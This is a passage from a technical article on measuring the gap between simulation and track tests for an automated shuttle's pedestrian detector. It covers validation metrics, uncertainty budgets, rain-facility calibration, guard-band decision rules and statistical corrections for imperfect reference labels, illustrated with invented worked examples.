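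The simulated scene can differ from the recorded one before the simulated sensor produces any data. Elster notes that some simulation tools treat a recorded path as a target for their own steering control, so the virtual vehicle strays from it. Interpolating between time stamps adds more error. If the virtual shuttle is 0.3 m too close to the dummy, the detector's real and simulated distance readings will differ by 0.3 m even if the sensor model is perfect. Testers should compare the virtual vehicle's actual path with the recording. According to Elster, several earlier studies claimed to transfer recordings into simulation exactly, without any experiment to support the claim.

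The virtual objects need to be checked just as carefully. In Elster's measurements, the model of car strongly affected the radar cross section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar waves. A generic virtual car may therefore reflect radar waves much more or less strongly than the car on the track.

Testers also need to repeat each test, both in the simulator and on the track. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that some simulators give different outcomes when the same test runs twice, which makes the gap harder to measure. Real runs vary too. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds a dummy in a dark coat in 70% of track runs and 80% of simulated runs. One run of each would disagree 38% of the time, but two track runs would disagree 42% of the time, so testers can learn almost nothing about this simulator from a single disagreement.

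### Comparing signals, outputs and verdicts

Testers can compare the two halves of a pair at the level of the sensor signal, the perception output or the verdict.

Testers can compare simulated and real radar data at several stages of processing. The data start as a grid of power values, one for each combination of distance, speed and direction. A threshold then picks out the strong values as detections, and further software groups the detections into objects. Comparing the data at each stage helps engineers find where a difference arises. For instance, a simulated dummy that reflects slightly too weakly may produce almost the right power values but still fall below the threshold, so the radar doesn't detect it.

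Many simulators leave out the physical effects that cause the largest differences from reality. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar et al., 2026) models several of them for lidars that count single photons. Such a sensor is blind for a moment after each detection, so in strong light it misses photons that arrive late and measures too short a distance. Glare from a highly reflective object can also create a phantom obstacle in front of it. A simulator that treats lidar as a noiseless range-finder produces neither error.

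Jungerman and colleagues simulated a commercial lidar by adjusting a model's parameters until its signals matched real recordings. The tuning reduced the average depth error and reproduced both faults. Testers who tune a simulator this way need to check it against recordings they didn't use for tuning, as with the lens flare in the shuttle example.

Close agreement between real and simulated signals shows only that the sensor model reproduces the features testers chose to measure. Real and simulated lidar might return the same number of points from a pedestrian, but if the simulated points outline her legs more clearly, the detector may find her more easily in simulation.

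To compare outputs, testers run the same version of the detector on the sensor data from the track and from the simulator. If it reports the dummy at 40.2 m on the track and 40.1 m in the simulator, the remaining differences between the signals had little effect on the reported position in that scene. Another detector might be more sensitive to them.

Verdicts are closest to the decision testers have to make, but they are coarse. If the dummy is at 40 m and the detector places it at 40.4 m on the track and 39.6 m in the simulator, both results pass the 0.5 m limit. Yet the two positions are 0.8 m apart, and the errors have opposite signs. Positions of 40.49 m and 40.51 m get different verdicts, although they are only 2 cm apart.

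Miss rates can agree by coincidence too. In the earlier invented comparison in rain of 8 mm per hour, the detector missed 0.61% of real pedestrians and 0.55% of simulated ones. Suppose the testers rebuild each of the 10,000 real crossings in the simulator and get the same rates, with 61 people missed in the recordings and 55 in the simulator, but only 20 people are missed in both. The simulator failed to reproduce 41 real misses and produced 35 misses that didn't occur in the recordings. Its overall miss rate may still be useful under those conditions, but engineers couldn't rely on the simulator to show which pedestrians the detector misses. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation between runs, which repeating the real crossings would reveal.

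These comparisons are simplest when the vehicle follows a fixed path. If the detector's output controls the brakes, a detection that comes half a second later in one run changes the vehicle's position, and the real and simulated runs contain different scenes from then on. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* cites studies in which the inputs that caused failures differed between tests on fixed inputs and tests with this feedback. Agreement on recordings is therefore some evidence that a simulated drive is realistic, but it isn't enough on its own.

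### The double validation metric

A simulated sensor's output can be wrong on average, or right on average but with too little scatter. Testers can often correct an average error by subtracting it. Too little scatter is harder to correct and makes a detector look more consistent than it is. The double validation metric, which Elster developed further from earlier work by Rosenberger, gives a separate number for each error.

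The metric uses cumulative distributions. Let $F(x)$ be the share of real readings that are no greater than $x$, and let $\tilde F(x)$ be the same share for simulated readings. Plotted together, the two curves enclose areas. Call the area where the simulated curve lies above the real one $d^-$ and the area where it lies below $d^+$. An older measure, the area validation metric, adds them:

$$d_{\text{AVM}} = \int |F(x) - \tilde F(x)|\,dx = d^- + d^+$$

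The double validation metric first takes their difference, which is the bias:

$$d_{\text{bias}} = d^- - d^+$$

For two single curves, this equals the real mean minus the simulated mean. The next step shifts the simulated curve by the bias, so that the means coincide, and measures the area that remains:

$$d_{\text{CAVM}} = \int |F(x) - \tilde F(x - d_{\text{bias}})|\,dx$$

This second number reflects the difference in spread and shape. Both numbers are in the same unit as the measured quantity, so testers who measure distance can set limits for them in metres.

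In an invented example, a real lidar and two simulators each measure the distance to a fixed target four times. When two lists of measurements are equally long, the area between their curves is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries after both lists are sorted.

| | Readings (m) | Area metric (m) | Bias (m) | Difference in spread (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lidar | 39.7, 39.9, 40.1, 40.3 | | | |
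| Simulator A | 40.1, 40.2, 40.2, 40.3 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| Simulator B | 39.9, 40.1, 40.3, 40.5 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

For simulator A, the sorted differences are −0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and 0 m. They average −0.20 m, so the simulated distances are 0.20 m too long on average. Shortening every simulated distance by 0.20 m leaves differences of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 m, with an average absolute value of 0.15 m. The older area metric is 0.20 m for both simulators, although B needs only a constant correction and A also has too little scatter.

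The metric compares two collections of readings without pairing each real reading with its simulated one, which is reasonable for repeated measurements of one target. But suppose the four readings came from four different scenes and a third simulator produced the same values in reverse order. Both numbers would be zero, although the simulator would be wrong by 0.6 m in two of the scenes. When the scenes differ, testers should also look at the difference between the real and simulated readings for each scene.

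### What uncertain measurements leave unproved

The real measurement in a pair has its own uncertainty, and Elster criticises several earlier validation methods for neglecting it. The target's exact position is unknown, so simulating only the measured position is not enough. If the reference instrument gives 10 m with an uncertainty of 0.02 m, Elster's procedure repeats the simulation at 10 m and at other values between 9.98 m and 10.02 m.

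Each run gives a cumulative curve. The highest and lowest curves enclose a band called a probability box, and repeated real measurements produce a second box. The metric is the area between the two boxes, so places where they overlap add nothing to it.

This overlap limits what a validation can show. The shuttle's earlier error budget had a standard uncertainty of about 9 cm with good timing, or 18 cm when doubled. For a dummy measured at 40 m, testers would therefore run the simulation at distances from 39.82 m to 40.18 m. A simulator that places every object 15 cm too far away could then score zero for both bias and spread, because the real curve would lie inside the simulated box. That score would mean only that the test had found no difference larger than its own uncertainty, not that the simulator was accurate to a few centimetres.

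Less careful measurements can thus make a simulator look better. Elster constructs a case in which one box is much wider than the other and both parts of the metric are zero, although most of the underlying curves differ. The box also does not show how the curves are distributed inside it. Nine recordings near one edge and one outlier near the other produce the same box as ten recordings spread evenly between the two edges. Elster concludes that the boxes need adapting before the metric can give a meaningful result in such cases.

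Elster checked the reference instruments against a "super-reference", using light barriers for absolute positions and a tow bar for relative ones. The tests confirmed the instruments' accuracy. But the radar's own readings also vary, and the more repeatable they are, the stricter the requirements on the simulation model.

Elster derived the acceptance criteria for radar models from real measurements, using the same metric to compare measurements made on different days and in dry and rainy conditions. Suppose two series of real measurements, recorded on different days with the same equipment, differ by a bias of 0.12 m. Testers then cannot justify requiring a simulator to come within 0.05 m of either series unless they can find out what changed between the days and control it.

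### Measuring simulated rain along the sensor's path

Some facilities simulate rain physically by spraying water over a test lane. The sensors are real, but the rain is artificial, so testers have to measure how far it departs from natural rain. Test reports usually give only the nominal intensity, which is the value set on the equipment. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites calibration measurements showing that this value can be misleading. At one facility, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. At another, settings of 17 and 175 mm per hour produced about 19 and 139 mm per hour.

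Simulated rain can have the right intensity but the wrong drop sizes and speeds. A drop 2 mm across holds as much water as eight 1 mm drops, but the eight together block twice as much of a light beam. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. Xia and colleagues found that their test facility produced many small, slow drops, and that in some places drop size and speed were only weakly related.

They set the equipment to "drizzle" and measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. The points formed five parallel paths along the lane. At each point, a laser instrument counted the drops by size and speed. The researchers later added a sixth path between two of the others and estimated its rain by interpolation.

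To find the natural rain that a path best represents, they first gave each point a realism score. They took natural-rain samples of similar intensity from a library of more than 10,000 one-minute recordings and averaged their drop counts. The score measures how closely the drops at the point match that average, with deductions for drops of a kind that the natural samples lack. The equivalent rainfall of the path is then an average weighted by realism:

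$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the rain intensity at point $i$ and $w_i$ is its realism score. Suppose three points have intensities of 6, 10 and 14 mm per hour and scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Their plain average is 10 mm per hour. The equivalent rainfall is 11.4 / 1.3, or about 8.8 mm per hour, because the heaviest rain was the least realistic.

The uncertainty starts as the standard error of this weighted average. Xia and colleagues increase it if the path's realism falls below a threshold, and again if a lidar responds differently than it does in natural rain. To check the lidar's response, they counted the laser points on a dummy 20 m away, measured how strongly the dummy reflected the laser, and compared both values with recordings of the same type of lidar and dummy in natural rain.

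| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10.96 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.84 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.18 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.31 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.41 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.86 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

One setting produced equivalent rainfall from 5.48 to 13.19 mm per hour, depending on the sensor's path. Xia and colleagues prefer paths IV and VI, which combine moderate realism with small uncertainties. Path V had the most realistic drops, but along it the lidar recorded many more points on the dummy than in comparable natural rain.

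The published uncertainties may be too small. Along path IV, the local intensity varied with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm per hour. Nine independent measurements with that scatter would give a standard error of about 0.6 mm per hour, twice the published figure even after it was widened. The published figure is probably lower because the calculation also counts interpolated points, which add no new measurements. Path VI is interpolated throughout, and averaging its neighbours probably smoothed out some of the variation.

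The study covers one setting at one facility, and the amount of widening depends on coefficients that the researchers chose. The lidar results also can't independently confirm the preferred paths, because they helped to determine the uncertainties. Still, the measured differences between paths are large enough to show that neither the label "drizzle" nor a single number describes the test well.

### Whether a model uses the same evidence in both images

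A perception model can give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy while relying on different features. It might steer correctly by the lane markings in the real image and by a bright patch of sky in the copy. The outputs would match in that scene, but in another simulated scene the patch might move or disappear, and the model might steer incorrectly.

In the preprint *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested how often matching outputs come with matching evidence. They took 96 pairs of images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic copy of some KITTI drives. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic counterpart for every real image. Three fixed models then processed the images, one predicting a steering angle, one marking the drivable area and one marking lane lines.

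To locate the evidence in an image, their software searches for a small change to the pixels that shifts the model's output by a set amount. Among the changes that achieve at least 80% of the shift, it keeps the smallest. The places where the pixels changed most are those to which the output is most sensitive. The software averages the changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells to make a map, and compares the maps of the real and synthetic images:

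$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\left(M_{\text{real}}(p) - M_{\text{syn}}(p)\right)^2$$

where $M(p)$ is the average change in cell $p$. A small $D$ means that the model relied on similar parts of both images to a similar degree.

Output agreement barely predicted agreement in the evidence. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, $D$ would fall as output agreement rose, and their rank correlation would be close to −1. On the 96 pairs, it was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 further pairs from two scenes absent from the generators' training data, the correlations were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02, respectively.

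A weak correlation would also appear if the maps were mostly noise, so Safaei and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering model to take its output from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model's output. The first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's maps also differed from the original model's maps about twice as much as the second copy's did.

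This is good evidence that the method can detect a changed reason for a steering output. A similar control did not work for the other two models. A second way of locating evidence, based on how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, agreed well with the first for the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). There was little relation between evidence and output with the second method too, so the general result doesn't depend on one method, but the value of $D$ for a particular generator may depend on which method is used.

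The outputs also often disagreed, with the real and synthetic drivable areas overlapping by only about 0.45 on average, so many pairs had no close match to explain. Safaei and colleagues counted the cases that ranked high for both apparent similarity and mismatched evidence. These cases made up 14.8% of the total, compared with the 13.5% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The excess is small, but the cases are useful because engineers can inspect each one.

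All the images came from one family of datasets, and none of the three models detected pedestrians. Training the generators to reduce the mismatch didn't significantly improve on the basic generator, although a simpler adjustment had done so in earlier work by some of the same researchers. A large mismatch is a reason to doubt a result, but a small one doesn't validate the simulator, so for the shuttle the method would be most useful for picking out simulated scenes to inspect more closely.

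### From a measured gap to an uncertainty figure

Once testers have a set of paired track and simulator runs, they can correct new simulated results within the validated domain and estimate their uncertainty. In the invented shuttle test, they record 25 approaches to a dummy on the track and rebuild each one in the simulator. For each pair, they subtract the detector's position error in the simulator from its error on the track. The average difference is +0.08 m, so the detector's reports in the simulator are, on average, 0.08 m too near. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 m.

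The average becomes the correction. If the detector's error in a new simulated approach is +0.20 m, the best estimate of its real error is +0.28 m. The uncertainty of that estimate has three parts: the scatter between scenes, the doubt about an average from only 25 pairs, and any bias in the reference, perhaps from the position of an antenna. With 0.05 m for this last part, adding in quadrature gives

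$$u = \sqrt{0.10^2 + \frac{0.10^2}{25} + 0.05^2} \approx 0.11 \text{ m}$$

The result is +0.28 m with an expanded uncertainty of about 0.23 m, which gives an interval from 0.05 m to 0.51 m. The spread part of the double validation metric does not belong in this sum, because it measures how much two distributions differ in width and shape and can be zero even when the individual pairs disagree badly.

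For a miss rate, the calculation uses the pedestrians on whom the two halves of the pair disagree. In the 10,000 rebuilt crossings, 41 people were missed only in the real recordings and 35 only in the simulator. The gap is 6 in 10,000, or 0.06 percentage points, and its standard uncertainty is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{41 + 35}}{10{,}000} = 0.087 \text{ points}$$

Without the pairing, the same 61 and 55 misses would give 0.108 points. Pairing helps because the 20 people missed in both halves cancel out.

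Suppose the simulator gives a miss rate of 0.50% for 100,000 pedestrians in rain of 7 mm per hour, and the testers have reason to apply the same gap there. The corrected rate is 0.56%, with an expanded uncertainty of about 0.18 points. Chance variation among the simulated pedestrians adds little to that uncertainty.

The expanded uncertainty should also account for uncertainty in the test conditions. Suppose the testers made the real recordings in a spray facility where the equivalent rainfall was uncertain by 0.95 mm per hour, as on path I. Between 4 and 8 mm per hour, the shuttle's real miss rate rose from 0.42% to 0.61%, or about 0.05 points for each extra millimetre per hour. The uncertainty in rainfall therefore contributes another 0.045 points, which raises the expanded uncertainty to about 0.20 points. Testers cannot yet convert a mismatch in image evidence into a miss rate in a comparable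 way, so they should report it alongside the expanded uncertainty.

More simulation reduces only part of the uncertainty. If the testers average the position error over 1,000 simulated approaches, the scatter between scenes contributes almost nothing, but the other two parts still leave a standard uncertainty of about 0.054 m. To lower that figure, the testers would have to record more real approaches or measure the antenna's position more accurately.

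## Correcting results for the oracle's error

If testers know how large the reference's errors are, they can often remove much of the effect of those errors from the results. For positions, they subtract the variance of the reference's error from the variance of the measured error.

### Subtracting the reference's scatter

When the detector's errors and the reference's errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the variance of the measured differences. Testers know the standard deviation $o$ of those differences and the reference's standard uncertainty $r$, so they can work out the detector's own spread:

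$$s = \sqrt{o^2 - r^2}$$

Suppose the differences between the invented shuttle's detector and the reference have a standard deviation of 0.30 m. With the 9 cm reference from the earlier error budget, the detector's own standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.30^2 - 0.09^2}$, or 0.29 m. With the 22 cm reference, it is 0.20 m, a third less than the observed 0.30 m.

Testers can skip the correction if the reference meets the ten-to-one rule. If the reference is only slightly better than the system under test, as Brahmi and colleagues sometimes allow, the result depends heavily on the correction.

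A large correction magnifies any mistake in $r$. If the true uncertainty of the 22 cm reference could be anywhere from 18 to 26 cm, the detector's spread could be anywhere from 24 to 15 cm. For the 9 cm reference, a similar doubt of about a fifth changes the result by only about 1 cm. A large correction also magnifies chance variation. A spread calculated from 50 approaches is uncertain by about 10%, but after testers correct for the 22 cm, the corrected spread is uncertain by about 22%.

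Testers should subtract only errors that varied during the test. If the 20 ms timing error in the 22 cm budget was a constant delay, it added no scatter. In that case, the reference's varying errors were only about 9 cm, and the detector's spread was 29 cm. Subtracting the full 22 cm would make the detector look much more consistent than it is.

Sometimes the observed spread is smaller than the reference's stated uncertainty, so the correction would require the square root of a negative number. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the reference is better than its specification or shares errors with the system under test. Reporting a spread of zero would be wrong in any of these cases.

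### Guard bands and the inconclusive verdict

Subtracting variances describes the detector's performance over many cases, but it can't show whether one particular report was within 0.5 m, because nobody knows the reference's error in that case. JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement organisations, covers such decisions in *The Role of Measurement Uncertainty in Conformity Assessment*, also known as JCGM 106. If errors are normal and testers knew little about the value beforehand, the probability that it really is below an upper limit $T$ is

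$$p_c = \Phi\left(\frac{T - y}{u}\right)$$

where $y$ is the measured value, $u$ is its standard uncertainty and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a measured position error of 0.41 m and an uncertainty of 9 cm, the probability that the true error is below 0.5 m is 84%. At a measured error of 0.50 m, it is only 50%.

The simplest rule is to accept any measured value inside the limit, which JCGM calls simple acceptance or shared risk. A safer rule is guarded acceptance, in which testers move the pass mark inside the limit by a margin called a guard band. A common width for the guard band is the expanded uncertainty, $2u$, which keeps the probability of wrongly accepting a value at or below 2.3%. In guarded rejection, testers move the mark outside the limit, so they reject only values that clearly exceed it.

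Each of these rules has two outcomes. Using guarded acceptance and guarded rejection together produces a third, inconclusive, for results between the two marks. For the shuttle's limit of 0.5 m, the marks are as follows, ignoring the direction of the error:

| Standard uncertainty of the reference | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | Below 0.38 m | 0.38 to 0.62 m | Above 0.62 m |
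| 9 cm | Below 0.32 m | 0.32 to 0.68 m | Above 0.68 m |
| 22 cm | Below 0.06 m | 0.06 to 0.94 m | Above 0.94 m |

With the 22 cm reference, even a perfect detector would pass only about one case in five, because the reference's own scatter would usually produce a difference of more than 6 cm.

Simple acceptance is still reasonable when the uncertainty is small. JCGM gives the example of legal metrology, where inspectors accept an instrument if its measured error is within the limit, provided the expanded uncertainty is no more than a third of that limit. A third of the shuttle's limit is 0.17 m, so the 9 cm reference just misses this condition, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.18 m, and the 6 cm reference meets it with 0.12 m. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body for laboratories, includes a similar "constrained"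 form of simple acceptance and has an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty.

Guard bands are useful for decisions about single cases, but a failure rate should come from the corrected distribution. Suppose the detector makes 1,000 approaches with the 9 cm reference, and the measured differences are normal with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.30 m. About 714 approaches pass, 23 fail and 263 are inconclusive. If testers drop the inconclusive cases, the failure rate is 23 of 737, or 3.1%. If they ignore the uncertainty and count every difference above 0.5 m as a failure, the rate is 9.6%. Correcting the standard deviation for the reference's error reduces it to 0.29 m and gives a rate of about 8%, which is the right answer under these assumptions.

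### Who should bear the doubt

JCGM defines the consumer's risk as the risk of accepting something that breaks the requirement, and the producer's risk as the risk of rejecting something that meets it. For a given measuring system, reducing one increases the other. The guide treats how to balance them as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of each mistake.

In one of its examples, a machine makes electrical resistors, 10% of which are out of tolerance. The manufacturer inspects them with a guard band of a quarter of the expanded uncertainty. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts 84, one of which is bad, and rejects 16, seven of which are good. For both the resistors and the shuttle, the spread of the errors is about 0.6 times the limit, and the measurement uncertainty is about a third of that spread. A comparable guard band for the shuttle would therefore prevent most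 false passes but also reject a noticeable number of good reports.

Police checking speeds have the opposite priority: they give the driver the benefit of the doubt because a penalty requires good evidence. For a limit of 100 km/h and a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%, JCGM calculates that an officer who must be at least 99.9% sure the driver broke the limit should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

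Guarded acceptance is the right rule for releasing a shuttle on a public path, because a false pass endangers pedestrians. An inconclusive result must not count as a pass. The shuttle team could reasonably use guarded rejection when deciding whether to return a sensor to its supplier as defective.

Software testers also have to deal with doubtful results. *Known unknowns* (Elbaum and Rosenblum, 2014) made testing under uncertainty a subject for software engineering in general. A third verdict is useful in practice because each verdict leads to different work. Engineers look for a fault in the detector after a fail and usually stop looking after a pass. If the reference is too poor to support either verdict, testers should instead repeat the measurement or get a better instrument.

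The inconclusive verdict can also hide a bad detector's failures. Suppose a detector always places pedestrians 0.8 m too far away. It fails about 91% of cases with the 9 cm reference but only about 26% with the 22 cm reference, where nearly all the other cases are inconclusive. A developer who wanted few recorded failures would have a reason to choose the worse reference. Testers can prevent this by setting a maximum share of inconclusive cases in advance and treating any test that exceeds it as incomplete.

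### Correcting a miss rate for phantom labels

Hoss and colleagues explain that the voluntary safety standard UL 4600 requires manufacturers to support claims about perception performance with at least the false negative and false positive rates. Both rates depend on the labels. Objects missing from the labels don't distort the false negative rate if the omissions are independent of the system's own misses, but labels for objects that don't exist raise it, because the system is counted as having missed them.

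Let $t$ be the true miss rate and $\varphi$ the share of reference entries that are phantoms. If the detector never reports a ghost where there is a phantom label, the measured miss rate is

$$m = (1 - \varphi)\,t + \varphi$$

With a true rate of 0.5% and 1% phantom labels, this is 0.99 × 0.5% + 1%, or about 1.5%. The invented shuttle's limit is 1%, so a detector with half the permitted miss rate fails. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the correction:

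$$t = \frac{m - \varphi}{1 - \varphi} = \frac{1.495\% - 1\%}{0.99} = 0.5\%$$

This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Let $a$ be the probability that the test counts a miss when the detector made none, and $b$ the probability that it fails to count a real miss. Then

$$t = \frac{m - a}{1 - a - b}$$

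Setting $a = \varphi$ and $b = 0$ gives the formula for phantom labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the same estimator in terms of sensitivity, $1 - b$, and specificity, $1 - a$. They apply it to large language models that grade other models' answers. Like cheap labels, these graders can cover far more cases than people could, but they make systematic mistakes.

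The denominator measures how well the reference distinguishes misses from hits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For careful daytime labels, it is close to 1. If labels of blurred night images had $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.4$, the denominator would be 0.3, and the correction would more than triple the uncertainty in the measured rate.

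Testers seldom know the phantom share exactly. They may know only that it is between 0.5% and 1.5%. If the measured miss rate is 1.495%, the lower value gives a true miss rate of 1.0% and the upper value gives zero. The detector could miss nothing or be exactly at the limit, so the verdict is inconclusive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses this situation for language models by searching for the most likely result while keeping the error rates within stated bounds. This can narrow the estimate if the data contain other information about the error rates, but testers cannot tell which phantom share is right from the measured miss rate alone.

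The correction can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the measured rate is 0.8% and the assumed phantom share is 1%, the formula gives −0.2%. Replacing this with zero would hide a sign that the assumed share is too high for this test, perhaps because it came from other recordings.

Missing labels inflate the count of ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there. Suppose the labels omit 100 real pedestrians, the detector finds 99 of them, and it also reports 40 ghosts. The test counts all 139 detections as ghosts, more than three times the true number. Checking all 139 against a better source is usually easier than estimating how many to subtract.

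### How many labels to audit

To narrow the range for the phantom share, testers need an audit sample. If they check $n$ randomly chosen labels, each of a different person, the standard error of the phantom share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{n}}$$

Estimating a share of about 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001², or about 9,900 labels. Halving the standard error would take four times as many.

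An error in the phantom share changes the corrected miss rate by almost the same amount. Suppose the shuttle test has 10,000 reference entries, so the measured rate of 1.5% has a standard uncertainty of 0.12 percentage points. With a separate audit of 9,900 labels, the corrected rate is 0.5%, with an expanded uncertainty of about 0.31 points. The upper end is 0.81%, so the detector passes even with a guard band. If testers audit only 1,000 labels, the expanded uncertainty is about 0.67 points and the upper end is 1.17%, so the result is inconclusive.

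Audits of missing labels have similar uncertainties. For example, Penquitt and colleagues found 3.8% of objects missing from their new Cityscapes labels, and the 95% interval for that figure is about 0.3 percentage points either way. That margin is small enough for comparing two sets of labels, but it is nearly a third of the shuttle's permitted miss rate.

Testers can often reduce the work by choosing which labels to check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends dividing the audit between the kinds of case to shorten the final interval. In the shuttle test, all the phantom labels that raise the miss rate are among the 150 apparent misses. Checking those 150 would show that about 100 were phantoms and 50 were real misses. Testers could then calculate the true miss rate as 50 of 9,900 real pedestrians, or 0.5%, without checking thousands of correct hits.

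Stopping there would repeat the mistake of re-examining only disagreements. Some apparent hits may also be wrong, for example if the detector missed a pedestrian but reported a ghost close enough to count as a match. Suppose testers check a random 1,000 of the 9,850 hits and find no such error. The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate among hits is 0.38%, which would add 38 misses across the whole test. Even then, the miss rate would be about 0.9%, still below the limit, and testers would have made only 1,150 checks. They must also search some whole scenes for people missing from the reference, because neither part of this audit could find them.

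### Combining many cheap labels with a few good ones

Prediction-powered inference also uses an audit sample, but it doesn't need separate estimates of each kind of labelling error. Testers measure how much the oracle's labels change the average result in the audit sample, then apply that correction to the rest of the data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific studies that supplement a small set of measurements with a machine-learning model's predictions, and demonstrated it on data from fields including astronomy, genomics and ecology. It requires no assumptions about how the model works.

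For a miss rate, testers label a large number $N$ of cases cheaply and a random sample of $n$ further cases both cheaply and by a better method. The basic estimate is

$$\hat t = \bar c_N + (\bar y_n - \bar c_n)$$

where $\bar c_N$ is the miss rate from the cheap labels in the large set, $\bar c_n$ is the rate from the cheap labels in the audit sample, and $\bar y_n$ is the rate from the better method in the same sample. Suppose the cheap labels give 1.6% in the large set and 1.5% in the audit sample, while the better method gives 0.5% in the audit sample. The cheap labels are a full point too high on average, so the estimate is 1.6% − 1.0%, or 0.6%.

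This is not always an improvement on the audit sample alone. If the cheap labels are poor, the noise in the correction can outweigh the benefit of the extra cases. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a factor $\lambda$ that controls how much weight the cheap labels get:

$$\hat t = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar c_N - \bar c_n)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, testers use only the audit sample, and with $\lambda = 1$ they get the basic estimate. In the example, a factor of 0.3 gives 0.53%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$ even if the cheap labels are biased, and a suitable choice makes it at least as precise as the audit sample alone. The best value for large samples is

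$$\lambda^* = \frac{N}{N+n} \cdot \frac{\text{Cov}(y, c)}{\text{Var}(c)}$$

so the weight increases with how closely the cheap results follow the better ones.

The benefit depends strongly on the quality of the labels. Suppose the shuttle's testers have 100,000 cheaply labelled cases and 10,000 audited ones, the true miss rate is 0.5%, and phantom labels are the only errors. For simplicity, the rates here are shares of all reference entries. The formulas from Chen and colleagues give these standard errors, in percentage points:

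| Phantom labels | Audit sample alone | Basic estimate | Estimate with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| 0.1% | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.035 |

With 1% phantom labels, the 100,000 cheap labels contain twice as many false misses as real ones, so the basic estimate is worse than one that ignores the cheap labels entirely. Choosing $\lambda$ well makes them somewhat useful. With 0.1% phantom labels, the cheap labels halve the standard error.

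Chen and colleagues compared these estimators and proved that the basic estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also proved that, for yes-or-no results, no regular estimator using the same data can do better in large samples than the version with the best $\lambda$. In the shuttle example with 1% phantom labels, the standard error is 0.108 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction and 0.107 for the basic estimate, so choosing $\lambda$ matters much more than choosing between those two methods.

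Testers can use the same calculation to decide how many cases to audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides sample-size formulas and warns that planners who treat predictions as gold-standard labels will collect too little data. For the shuttle, a standard error of 0.05 points would require about 19,900 cases if testers used audited cases alone. Adding 100,000 unaudited cases reduces the number they must audit to about 14,200 if 1% of the labels are phantoms and to about 4,000 if 0.1% are.

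Prediction-powered inference can also correct for missing labels, provided testers sample stretches of recording instead of labels. Suppose that in 10,000 audited stretches, the cheap labels include 9,920 pedestrians, 70 of whom the detector missed, while a thermal camera and a drone reveal 10,000 pedestrians and 150 misses. The cheap labels omitted 80 people, all of whom the detector missed too, or 0.008 per stretch. If the cheap labels in the other recordings also show 0.992 pedestrians and 0.007 misses per stretch, testers add 0.008 to both figures. The estimated miss rate is then 1.5%, instead of the 0.7% from the cheap labels alone. The phantom-label formula cannot make this correction because it starts from a list that doesn't contain the 80 people.

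The oracle's result can be a fraction instead of a yes or no. Penquitt and colleagues kept the share of annotators who gave each answer as a "soft label" and extended the average-precision score to use these labels. Similarly, if a detector misses a doubtful figure that 40% of people recognised as a pedestrian, that could count as 0.4 of a miss. This is reasonable if about 40% of such figures really are pedestrians. If they are not, an audit sample can correct the average.

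In automated driving, *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a closely related method, with simulation replacing the cheap labels. The researchers rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator, then measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the deviation from the lane's centre line in both the recordings and the simulations. Combining these pairs with additional simulated scenes reduced the variance of the real-world estimates by up to 82.9%. In the best case, 138 paired intersection scenes were as informative as 807 real scenes without simulation.

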